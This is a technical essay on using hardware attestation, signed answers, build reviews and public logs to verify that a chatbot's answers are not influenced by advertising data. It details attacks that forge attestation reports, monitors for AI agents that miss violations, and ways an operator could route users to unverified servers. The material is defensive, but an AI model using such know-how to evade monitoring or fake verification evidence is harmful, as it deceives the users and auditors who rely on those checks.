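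Two valid reports do not show that the two chips are working together. OpenAI could send the report of a protected GPU in one building while an unprotected GPU in another did the work. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, deal with this by having the protected virtual machine include the GPU's report in a statement about each use of the model:

Sign(H(w, x, y), G)

where w stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the output and G for the GPU's report. The verifier checks the GPU's report along with Intel's. Much still depends on the software in the virtual machine, which has to make sure that G comes from the GPU it is actually using and refuse to send data to any other. A careless program could sign a G from elsewhere, and the signature would look the same.

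### What it costs

Duddu and He, citing benchmarks from 2024 to 2026, put the overhead of running a language model inside a TEE at less than 7%. If each server became 7% slower, an operator with 1,000 servers would need about 75 more. The overhead is probably this low because most of the work stays inside the GPU. The figure may not apply to the largest models, which run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

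The alternative is to rely on cryptography without trusted hardware. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token from a model with seven billion weights, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours.

Signing the reports adds very little time. On a test machine with an Intel processor and an H100, Duddu and He took 58 to 65 seconds to hash each model's seven to nine billion weights, which they did once, at startup. At the same speed, hashing a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take around two hours. That would be awkward for a service that often restarts its servers, but several processors could each hash a part of the file.

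The KNOX team measured three to five milliseconds for a hardware report. To avoid this delay for every answer, a program can create a signing key inside the TEE, put the public half into one hardware report, and sign everything afterwards with the private half. Each signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. The user then has to check how old the hardware report is, because it shows the firmware's state only at the time the processor made it.

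Signing answers in batches saves more. The server hashes each answer, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and signs that one. The hashes form a Merkle tree. In a batch of 1,024 answers, a user needs ten other hashes, or 320 bytes, to confirm that their answer is included. These hashes don't reveal anyone else's answer if the server adds a random value to each answer before hashing it. But the signature arrives only after the whole batch is complete.

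### Weights, prompts and settings

The launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine loads at launch. Weights are usually loaded from storage later, and the system prompt and feature flags may come from a configuration service that staff can edit at any time. If the approved program fetches its system prompt over the network, its measurement is the same whether the prompt is neutral or contains "recommend our partners where relevant".

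The simplest way to cover the prompt is to include it in the software that the hardware measures. For the weights, the approved program can contain the expected hash and load only a file that matches it. The program can also hash whatever it loads and extend a register with the result, which leaves the verifier to decide whether those weights are acceptable.

In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) check weights with less computation by hiding watermarks in a model's layers and having a TEE on the device check a random sample of layers while the model runs outside the TEE. They want to stop resellers from putting unauthorised models on a manufacturer's devices, so they can treat the device's operating system as trustworthy. The method would not suit ChatGPT, because the operating system on its servers belongs to the company that users want to check.

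Indirect references are a common weakness. In Umbra's layout, one register holds the hash of a configuration file that lists the software packages to run. If such a file identifies a package by a label like "latest", the operator can reassign the label to new software without changing the file or its hash. To prevent this, the file has to identify each package by the package's hash.

Twenty feature flags that can each be on or off give 1,048,576 combinations, too many for reviewers to examine individually. OpenAI would have to fix the flags' values in the measured software, or the proof would have to hold for every combination.

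KNOX is a real example of a system whose hardware report leaves something out. It runs AI agents under rules that limit which system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel) a program may make. In a test with 100 cases, the program that checks the agent's actions stopped 74% of the forbidden behaviour by itself, and adding filters in the kernel raised this to 100%. But Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware report does not directly measure those filters, so it can't show that the software installed them. A verifier has to rely on somebody having read the code that installs them. The team proposes recording the filters in one of the later registers.

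The answering server's report also does not cover other machines. If a search service, memory store or router can affect the context, either it needs its own report or the answering program needs a way to check what that machine sends.

### Attesting individual answers

Users who have checked the attestation report know that an answer came from the approved program, because it arrived over the connection named in the report. They can't prove this to anyone else, because both ends of an encrypted connection hold its keys, so a user could have invented the answer. Several recent schemes add signatures that an auditor or a court could check later.

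Duddu and He's Trusted Model Environment is for people who want a language model to work on private data that they won't show each other. One person might hold a medical record and another a question about it. The system signs three statements, the last of which includes the first two:

σ_model = Sign(H(weights), n)

σ_input = Sign(H(input), n)

σ_answer = Sign(H(prompt, σ_input, σ_model, answer), n)

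A verifier may conclude from the last of these that the identified model produced this answer from the identified inputs and system prompt. Anyone who later swaps the weights or changes an input breaks the chain.

A ChatGPT user could recompute the hashes of their own question and the answer. For private material such as the system prompt, Duddu and He assume that the owner publishes a hash in advance. The user can then confirm that OpenAI used the prompt it committed to, but can't see its contents, so a prompt written to favour sponsors would also produce valid signatures. The user also can't conclude that OpenAI selected the inputs without ad data. If bids had influenced which web pages were included in the context, σ_input would still correctly identify those pages.

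KNOX records every step an agent takes. It is meant for regulators who want to test an AI system without seeing its weights. From the user's request, a planning model writes a policy that lists the expected tool calls, the permitted system calls and any laws that apply. A monitor then checks each action before it happens. The system hashes every step into a chain,

c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ m_i),

where m_i is the hash of step i, and one hardware report covers the end of the chain together with the record's structure. If someone deletes, alters or reorders a step, the final hash no longer matches.

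A regulator can conclude that the policy came from the user's request, that the monitor checked every recorded action before the tool ran, and that the record is complete. The monitor could still have made mistakes. Its checks that compare an action with the planned one are exact and made no errors in the tests, but a language model judges whether an action complies with privacy law. In the runs with one of the three agent models, that judge blocked only 81.8% of the violations.

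A similar policy for ChatGPT might allow the answering service to contact the search index but not the ad database. For ordinary chatbots, Duddu and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which a judge model assesses the inputs and outputs and the system-call rules are unnecessary. This would be worse for keeping ads out of answers, because it drops an exact rule about where data can come from and relies on a model to detect influence in the text.

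*AEX* (Guan, 2026) needs no special hardware. It addresses unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and may not deliver what they claim. An earlier audit that Guan cites found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. AEX adds to the response a signed field that links a hash of the request to a hash of the output. A verifier can then conclude that a particular issuer, such as OpenAI, vouched for this answer to this request.

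Guan says that AEX does not prove that an answer is true, that a particular set of weights produced it, or that there were no hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems. A dishonest issuer can sign anything. Hidden prompts are the main concern for a user worried about ads, so AEX can't settle whether advertising data reached the answer.

AEX could still help in two ways. If a shoe company or a research group published the 7,100 answers from the paired test described earlier, signatures would stop OpenAI from claiming that the testers had made them up. AEX would also suit the stream in which ChatGPT delivers both answers and ads. Adding an ad block changes the signed output, so the program that adds it would have to sign a receipt linking the original answer to the combined version. In principle, the user's app could then remove the ad blocks and check that the rest matches what the answering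 service signed. This would show that the text had not changed on its way to the user, but ad data could still have reached the model before it wrote the answer.

Each of these signatures describes a single run, so, like a log, it can't establish noninterference. The code measurement is more useful because it identifies the program, and a proof about a program covers every run it could have.

### From "this code ran" to "this code keeps ads out"

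A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show how well it works. The Trusted Model Environment, for example, includes a second model that checks answers for leaks of private data. In one of Duddu and He's tests, that model caught 75% of the real leaks. For each leak it missed, the system would issue a valid signed statement that the model had found nothing wrong.

To get from a measurement to answer independence, a user needs an argument with three parts:

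- the processor's report shows that the server loaded a program with measurement h;
- a reproducible build shows that certain source code compiles to a program with measurement h;
- a review or a proof shows that this source code keeps ad data away from answers.

Reviewers read source code, but the processor hashes the compiled program, and outsiders usually can't tell whether one came from the other. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because build tools insert dates, folder names or items in an arbitrary order. One different byte changes the whole hash. A build is reproducible if the developers have removed these differences, so that anyone who compiles the source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several independent groups can then compile OpenAI's code and confirm that the resulting file's hash is h.

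Signed build records are a weaker substitute. Guan mentions in-toto, a system in which each step in producing software adds a signed statement to a chain. If OpenAI's build server signs the statement that links source to program, the user still has to trust OpenAI's claim that the program was built from that source.

If OpenAI doesn't want to publish its source code, it could let a few reviewers read and compile the code under a confidentiality agreement, then publish only the measurements they approve. Users would have to trust the reviewers, but that is still better than trusting the company that sells the ads. This is particularly true if the app requires approval from two or three reviewers who don't depend on OpenAI for most of their income.

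Nobody can rebuild the weights in this way, because training a large model again would cost far too much and would probably not produce exactly the same weights. A hash of the weights shows that every user gets the same ones, but not what went into training them.

Reviewers also have to look for ordinary security holes, because a measurement describes the program only as it was when it loaded. If a bug in the code that reads web pages lets a malicious page take control of the answering program, the program's behaviour can change while its measurement stays the same. A reviewer who only looks for connections to the ad database could easily miss such a bug. A proof that covers the compiled program's behaviour for every possible input would rule out this kind of takeover.

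A public log addresses the risk that OpenAI shows reviewers one version of its code and runs another for some users. The log is a list of approved measurements that anyone can read, and its operator can add entries but not edit them. The user's app connects only to servers whose measurements are on the list. Like the batches of answers, the log can be a Merkle tree, so an app needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a measurement is among a million entries. The log's operator could still show different lists to different people, so outsiders have to compare the signed summaries they receive.

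A log preserves evidence of a bad version, though it can't stop OpenAI from releasing one that a reviewer approves by mistake. If a version of the answering service ran for a single afternoon in December, its measurement would still be in the log in January, and auditors could ask to see its source code.

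## A worked design for an attested answering service

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI models inside protected hardware and offer some evidence of which software runs there. They built these services to keep people's messages private, but a provider that wanted to keep ad data out of its answers could reuse most of the parts.

### Three services in use

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the user's device. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised to publish every production build and list it in an append-only log. The device sends data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also forbids staff to load extra software while a server is running, so a measurement made when the server starts should still describe it hours later.

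MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes Apple's release of a security guide, the source code of some components, and tools for inspecting each release on a Mac. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious break-ins, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Any researcher can therefore review the service, but no single public report appears to set out what researchers have found. In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple still approves all the software, and said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

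Google's Private AI Compute gives phones access to larger models in Google's data centres. Its servers attest to the software they have loaded, but a central Google system checks the reports, and the phone trusts a key that Google controls. Google publishes hashes of the programs in a ledger. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the service for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). They spent 100 person-days on the review and found 11 issues, none rated above medium risk. They noted that only Google and auditors it admits could verify the running software. In their view, the service protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decides to expose their data. This is the wrong protection for advertising, because the company itself would probably decide to let ads into answers. As of November 2025, Google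 planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is the closest system to what ChatGPT would need. Meta first used it for tasks such as summarising unread messages, and in May 2026 for a full chatbot mode, Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that the user's app compares the server's measurements with a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The measurements cover the operating system and the application. The log also contains hashes of the weights and system prompts, but Meta shows the files only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

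Two firms reviewed Meta's service before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16 (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025). The reviewers concluded that the system would detect altered weights at startup and refuse to use them. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the server loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a Meta insider could have run extra code while the attestation still passed. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones open.

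### Data going out and data coming in

All three companies set out to prove that user data does not leak out, whereas an ad-isolated service would have to prove that ad data does not get in. None of the three attests this, and no other provider appears to attest any separation between its answers and its advertising. Incognito Chat comes nearest: The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports Meta's claim that its commercial systems cannot read the conversations. That blocks the flow from conversations to ads, a flow that answer independence allows, but does not address the flow from ads to answers.

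Anderson and colleagues checked whether any of the more than 370 services that Google's system could contact might receive private data. Reviewers checking for ad isolation would have to go through the same list to find out what each service sends back and where that information came from.

Meta's log includes the system prompt's hash, so Meta could not add a sponsor's name to the prompt without changing a public record. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), the logged items also include a list of trending topics that Meta feeds into the system. The hash identifies the list but doesn't show how Meta compiled it, so every check would still pass if advertisers' spending had moved a product onto the list.

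### The design

A version for ChatGPT would put the answering model in a TEE, with a program that accepts only these inputs:

- the system prompt, the settings and the weights, each of which the program hashes as it loads them and records in the attestation report;
- the user's messages and the service's own earlier answers;
- notes from past chats, which come from a memory service;
- web pages and product records, which come from a retrieval service;
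- the date, and a random seed chosen by the user's app.

OpenAI can't pick among several answers to suit an advertiser if the app supplies the random seed and the software gives the same result for every batch size.

The memory and retrieval services run in their own TEEs. The answering program checks their reports before it accepts anything from them, just as the user's app checks the answering program. Neither service can open the ad database. The retrieval service has its own index and applies the rule for product feeds described earlier.

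**The history filter.** The answering program signs each answer before the text leaves the TEE. On the next turn, the filter keeps the user's messages and any answer with a valid signature, and drops everything else. Ads lack this signature, so the filter can drop them without having to recognise them. This helps because ads come in many formats and OpenAI keeps adding new ones. The filter keeps an ad only if the user has asked about it with the button, which makes it part of the user's message.

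The virtual machine has no network card. It exchanges encrypted messages through a single channel to the host computer, and the program opens connections only to the user's app, the memory service and the retrieval service. OpenAI's staff control the host, so they can delay or drop these messages, but they can't insert an ad into them without breaking the encryption. Meta's service has a similar arrangement. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could originally have given Meta's virtual machine extra network connections, through which private data could have left. Meta fixed this flaw, which could have let ad data into an ad-isolated service.

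The outlet is a small program inside the TEE that picks one topic from a fixed list of 1,000 and sends the topic's number to the ads system. It sends nothing for sensitive conversations. It does not wait for a reply and cannot receive one.

Meta's service already has a narrow outlet of this kind, for web searches. PPC Land reports that a search query can be at most 100 characters long, that the model can send up to five per prompt, and that users can see the exact words. The ad outlet would be much narrower, because a topic number carries about 10 bits, whereas 100 characters can carry about 475 even if they are all lower-case letters and spaces. The ads system would also send nothing back, whereas search results come back into Meta's TEE.

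**The app.** The user's app refuses to send a message to any server whose report doesn't match a public list of approved software.

### One question about running shoes

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a half-marathon training plan, and an ad for Arrow, an invented shoe brand, appears below the answer. The user then asks, "Which running shoes should I get for wide feet, under $120?" Birch, another invented brand, sells suitable shoes but buys no ads.

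1. The app checks the server's report, picks a random seed, and sends the question and the conversation history.
2. The filter keeps the first question and the signed training plan. It drops the Arrow ad.
3. The model asks the retrieval service for wide running shoes under $120. The service returns six web pages and twelve product records, including shoes from Arrow and Birch.
4. The model recommends a Birch shoe first and an Arrow shoe second. The program signs the answer and sends it to the app.
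5. The outlet sends the number for "running shoes" to the ads system. Arrow wins the auction with a bid of $5 a click.
6. Software outside the TEE adds Arrow's ad to the stream. The app checks the signature on the answer and displays the ad in a separate box.

If Arrow had bid $3, or had never advertised, the first ad might have been different, but the filter would have dropped that one too. The retrieval service would have received the same request and returned the same pages. The model would have had the same inputs and produced the same answer, with Birch first.

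Step 3 is the weak point. If the retrieval service used a ranking model that OpenAI had trained on clicks, including clicks on ads, Arrow's pages might rank higher because people had clicked on its ads in the past. The server's report would still be genuine, the signatures would be valid, and the ads system would have sent no messages that day.

### The argument in five premises

The case for trusting an answer from this service can be written as an argument:

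1. The hardware report is genuine.
2. The measured build is the reviewed build.
3. That build reads only the listed inputs.
4. No listed input, the weights included, depends on ad data.
5. Every user's request goes to such a server.

Therefore, answers do not depend on ad data.

Premises 1 and 2 establish which program is running. The answer is determined entirely by the listed inputs (premise 3), and nothing advertisers do changes those inputs (premise 4), so nothing they do changes the answer. Premise 5 extends this result from one connection to the whole service.

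Attestation supplies only part of the evidence:

| Premise | Where the evidence comes from | Whom or what users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine report | Attestation | The chip makers |
| 2. Reviewed build | Attestation for the measurement, and a reproducible build for the link to the source code | The people who rebuild the software |
| 3. Only the listed inputs | Code review or a formal proof | The reviewers, or the assumptions of the proof |
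| 4. No dependence on ad data | Data lineage and audit | OpenAI's records and the auditors |
| 5. Every request | The app's check, and an audit of requests that arrive by other routes | Whoever supplies the app |

Premise 3 has to cover things not normally called inputs, such as the batch size or a network delay that makes a search time out. Either the software must cancel their effect or the list must include them.

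Premise 4 can hold only if the user's messages and the public web are held fixed, as they are in the noninterference equation, because ads can prompt users to ask questions and merchants can rewrite their web pages.

The conversation history needs a further step because it contains earlier answers. The first answer doesn't depend on any earlier ones, so it is free of ad data if its other inputs are. Each later answer depends on earlier answers and new inputs, so it is also free of ad data if the new inputs are. The same reasoning covers notes from past chats, as long as the memory service writes them only from the user's messages and signed answers.

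For the remaining inputs, auditors need data lineage, records that trace each piece of data back to its origin. OpenAI could produce some of these records with attestation. For example, it could build the search index inside a TEE, which would sign a statement identifying the program and files it used. The auditors would then ask where those files came from, and would eventually reach data supplied by a person or an ordinary computer. The weights are the hardest input to trace because so much data goes into training them.

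If, for illustration, premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have a 99% chance of being true, premise 4 has a 60% chance, and all five are independent, the chance that they all hold is about 57.6%. Better hardware that made premise 1 certain would raise this only to 58.2%, while raising premise 4 to 80% would bring it to about 77%. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

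### Who should hold the reference values

Whoever controls the list of approved measurements decides which software users' apps will trust. Apple approves its own software and relies on publication to expose any abuse. Meta uses an outside company, Cloudflare, but Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that such contractors have obligations to Meta and none to WhatsApp's users. The contractors' main reason not to help Meta cheat is the damage it would do to their own reputations.

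That review also found that Cloudflare was signing and publishing hashes but did not appear to keep a true append-only log. PPC Land reports that Meta's 2026 white paper describes such a log.

The ChatGPT app could require each build to be signed by OpenAI and by two of three outside reviewers, perhaps a security firm, a university group and a consumer organisation. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers could then release a build alone, and releases could continue when one reviewer was unavailable. OpenAI would probably have to pay the reviewers, but it could pay several years in advance into a fund it didn't control, so that a reviewer who refused to sign would not lose the next month's income.

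Each signature should also have a stated meaning that others can check, such as "We rebuilt this program and obtained the same hash." A claim like "This service is safe" is too vague to hold the signer to.

Weights and system prompts need separate treatment if OpenAI wants to keep them secret. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing them with a third party, so that people could later check exactly what the TEE ran. This would work well for a prompt, which is short, but a copy of the weights would be a valuable target for thieves, and OpenAI could reasonably refuse to hand one over. It could instead keep the weights and promise to show them to auditors on demand. The logged hash would stop OpenAI from substituting another file, but OpenAI could still claim to have lost the original.

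### Weekly updates

A review of one version is of limited use if the software changes a week later. According to PPC Land, Meta updates its base image, which contains the operating system, every week and its models at irregular intervals. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signature on that list expires after 24 hours.

Approvals must expire because an old approval can be as harmful as a false one. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could originally have kept using an old image of Meta's system indefinitely, even if it had known security holes. Meta added a timestamp, which the app now checks.

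The ChatGPT design makes weekly updates easier by measuring its parts separately. The argument that equal inputs give equal answers holds for any weights, so new weights don't require another review of the program. They do require new lineage records, because premise 4 has to hold for the new file. If the program changes, reviewers have to check again that it reads only the listed inputs, but the records for the weights remain valid.

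In a typical week, OpenAI might submit the changes on Monday. The reviewers would rebuild the program, read the new lines of code and the new prompt, and compare the lineage records with the previous week's. If two of them signed by Thursday, the new version would enter the log, and the old one would expire two weeks later. Ongoing conversations could move to the new version without losing their history, as long as the new version accepted the old one's signatures.

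Urgent security fixes can't wait until Thursday. One reviewer's signature might be enough to release such a fix, provided it expires after three days unless a second reviewer signs. OpenAI could misuse this route to release changes with less scrutiny. The log should therefore mark every emergency release, so that people could ask why if there were thirty in a year.

Reviewers also need to know why OpenAI chose a particular version. If it tested two prompts and kept the one that brought in more ad revenue, premise 4 would fail, even if the wording were harmless. The release record should state which results OpenAI based its choice on, and auditors should have access to the experiment to confirm that ad clicks and revenue played no part.

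### What a provider would object to

Reviewing the updates would be cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Three reviewers working two days a week each would spend 312 person-days a year, about three times the effort NCC Group put into Google's service. At an assumed $3,000 a day, that would cost $936,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of the $1 billion a year that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in by August 2026. The first full review and the lineage records for the weights would cost more.

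Computing is the larger expense. The TEE might add 7%, and attestations would be a small part of that, since Duddu and colleagues measured less than 1% for theirs. Software that gives the same result regardless of batch size might add 50%. Together these would raise the computing bill by about 60%, which OpenAI would be unlikely to accept for hundreds of millions of free users. It could instead use the slower software on a small share of servers, for paired tests, and run the rest at normal speed on machines that the ads system doesn't use. Answers on those machines would still vary slightly with traffic, but the variation wouldn't favour any advertiser.

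When NCC Group reviewed Meta's service, it used Llama 3 8B, a small model that fits on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and Meta says that the links between its current generation of GPUs are not encrypted. This is a real gap for privacy but a smaller one for ads, because OpenAI would have to attach equipment to the links and alter the model's internal numbers in a way that promoted a product, which would be extremely difficult. Apple's expansion suggests that size is becoming less of an obstacle, since Apple intends its protected servers in Google's data centres to handle complex reasoning and tool use.

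OpenAI would not want competitors to read its prompts or copy its weights. Confidential reviews would keep both secret, but users would have to trust the reviewers' reading of the prompt. OpenAI could reduce the trust required by publishing the parts of the prompt that deal with advertising and shopping.

**Monitoring and repairs.** Ad isolation does not require barring staff from users' data, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute does even during an outage. OpenAI would object to such a rule because it needs to investigate crashes and abuse. Staff could export logs and even whole conversations without affecting any answer, provided they could not write anything back to the service. An ad-isolated service could therefore omit some of the most restrictive parts of Apple's and Meta's designs, although users who also wanted privacy would still need them.

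Memory makes ChatGPT harder to protect than the existing services. Apple's and Meta's servers keep nothing after a request, so ads have no stored data to contaminate. ChatGPT keeps notes about users for months. Every program that can change those notes would have to run inside the boundary or send its changes through a reviewed filter. OpenAI would also have to decide what to do with notes made before the new system started. Deleting them would be safest, but users would dislike it. OpenAI could instead show users their old notes and keep only those they approved, although few users would notice that an ad had influenced a note such as "prefers cushioned shoes".

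Companies like OpenAI test many small changes at once, and having to record every variant in the log would slow this testing. Twenty approved variants a week would probably be manageable, but thousands of combinations of settings would not be unless one proof covered them all. OpenAI might worry more about losing some flexibility than about the cost of the hardware.

**No demand.** OpenAI could say that its promise is already true and that its users haven't asked for proof. This is a fairly strong business argument, since its competitors offer no such proof either. But OpenAI could start small by sending 1% of its traffic to attested servers and letting users choose them. Researchers could then put the same shopping questions to attested and ordinary servers running the same weights and prompt. About 3,550 answers from each, as in the earlier shoe-brand example, would probably be enough to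 detect a three-point difference in how often ChatGPT recommended an advertiser. Premise 5 would still fail for the other 99% of traffic, but outsiders could compare those answers with attested ones.

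## How attestation fails when the operator is the party being checked

Chip makers designed TEEs for customers who rent a machine from a cloud company and don't want to trust that company's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. The security model still requires customers to trust this company not to tamper with the running machine. That is probably acceptable to a bank that rents servers, because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customers. With chatbot ads, however, the company that could tamper with the machine is the one whose promise users want to check.

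### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes spying on a server's memory with second-hand parts that cost under $1,000, when researchers used to think it required about $170,000 of equipment. It was one of three such attacks published in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) covered another, Battering RAM, whose hardware cost less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where some of its authors work. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* described the third, which broke attestation for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a fourth attack, which works on current servers.

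| Attack | Chips | What an attacker gains | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | The key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from programs on AMD machines | Under $1,000 |
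| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Control of protected machines and forged measurements on TDX, with more limited effects on AMD | $159 in parts |

The forged reports matter more for answer independence than the stolen data. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign any report, even for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer. With one such key, a provider could make a thousand ordinary servers look like the approved answering service while adding sponsors' names to the model's context.

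DDRop achieves a similar result in a different way. An attacker can start a virtual machine with any software inside and have the processor sign the measurement of a trusted one. Someone has to visit the server once to fit a small device, which takes minutes, but the rest of the attack needs no physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access, but a company that runs its own data centre already has it.

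### The vendors' reply

Intel said its memory encryption is not meant to stop attacks like Battering RAM and WireTap, and it did not plan to give them a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

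This reply is fair to a customer who read the documentation. It is less helpful to a ChatGPT user, who would hear only that "the hardware vouches for the software". AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that AMD patched even though exploiting it required physical access.

The memory attacks are harder to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel offers a stronger mode on recent chips that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would not prevent DDRop's forged measurements. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

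His alternative is to prove who looks after the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that owns the processor signs a certificate for that identifier. The user's software checks the certificate along with the ordinary report, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme. Both schemes protect users against a stranger running his own server, but they assume that the certifying organisation is honest. If OpenAI signed the certificates, they would prove that OpenAI had the machine, but OpenAI is the company being checked.

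The scheme becomes useful if someone other than OpenAI certifies the hardware. OpenAI could place its attested servers with a hosting company that has no stake in OpenAI's ad revenue, under a contract that keeps OpenAI's staff away from the racks. The host would certify the chips and seal the machines. Faking a report by physical tampering would then require the two companies to collude, or someone from OpenAI to get past the host's guards.

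Users' apps could also limit the damage from a single stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one processor. If a server can write 200 answers a minute and apps report 50,000 answers in a minute attested with one processor's key, that key is probably being used on other machines. A cheating operator would have to steal keys from many machines to stay below the limit, which takes more visits and more people.

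### Attacks from the keyboard

Some recent attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which a malicious host can read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. An operator controls both by definition. The same page lists StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026 that lets a host run its own code inside a protected machine on five generations of AMD processors. Such a host could change an answer without changing the measurement taken at launch.

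Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware covered in April, also let malicious hosts forge reports. AMD's threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so AMD accepts responsibility for fixing these flaws. AMD offers updates for Fabricked in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. For Mior, AMD dated its firmware fix 12 August but did not plan to give server makers the full platform update until December.

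A user's app can refuse reports from unpatched firmware once a patch exists. Until then, it must either reject every affected server or accept reports that the operator may have forged. A service that ran on both Intel and AMD machines could at least switch off the affected kind for a few months.

### Whether a large provider would do it

A company like OpenAI would probably not forge attestation reports, even though it could easily afford the equipment. Forging them would involve fitting a device to a server's memory, which nobody could explain innocently. The company has easier ways to favour advertisers, such as a search ranker trained on ad clicks, and the team that built the ranker could honestly say it was trying to improve relevance.

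A forgery also needs people to carry it out and keep quiet. Suppose twenty employees know, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that the forgery stays secret for three years is 0.98^60, or about 30%. These figures are invented and assume that the employees act independently, but they show how quickly the risk adds up. Advertisers and users could also sue, and a court could order the company to hand over internal messages. Forged evidence would then turn a dispute about what "influence" means into a fairly simple case of fraud.

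Large companies sometimes cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The scheme lasted for years before researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road, and it cost the company over 30 billion euros. The expected punishment didn't deter the people involved. Attacks run from a keyboard need fewer participants than attacks that require repeated visits to servers, so they deserve more weight here than the cheap devices that received press coverage.

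Physical attacks are therefore a poor reason to dismiss attestation for this purpose, although they limit what it can prove. An operator can still lie by attacking the hardware, but doing so is deliberate, technical and risky for those involved. The failures that follow are more worrying because they leave the hardware working exactly as designed.

### Sending some users elsewhere

OpenAI could run an attested service that works as claimed and still send most users to ordinary servers. It might do this for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of protected machines when demand is high.

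The design already counters this, because the app refuses to use such servers. Similarly, a client using Guan's AEX can mark a signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of quietly sending an unsigned answer. Users would see more error messages, and OpenAI would be tempted to add a fallback for the sake of reliability. Any fallback should carry a visible warning.

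The user's app also has to check that it has reached the machine it asked for. SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research on attested TLS, a way of building attestation into encrypted connections. An attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. Sakurai suggests checking who owns the processor. That would help if the compromised machine belonged to an outsider, but it would not distinguish between two machines in OpenAI's own fleet.

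OpenAI writes the ChatGPT app, so it could weaken the check in an update. People who use ChatGPT in a browser are even more exposed, because the browser downloads the page's code again on each visit and OpenAI could send different code to different people. An independent app or browser extension would remove this risk for people who install it, but they would probably be a small minority.

Random testing is of limited help because OpenAI could keep accounts that look like researchers' away from unattested servers. If it instead sent 1% of all requests to those servers at random, 300 test requests would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Auditors would do better to compare totals. Each attested server could keep a signed count of the answers it had written, and advertisers already receive totals of the ads OpenAI has shown for them. If OpenAI bills for ads beneath 500 million answers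 in a week and the attested servers' signed counts add up to only 480 million, then at least 20 million answers came from unattested servers. This check covers only answers with ads, and it depends on advertisers sharing their figures.

### Showing different lists to different people

If OpenAI or the log's operator can give one person a different list of approved measurements, it can make that person's app accept a server that everyone else's app would reject. Reviewers won't notice, because they see the same list as everyone else.

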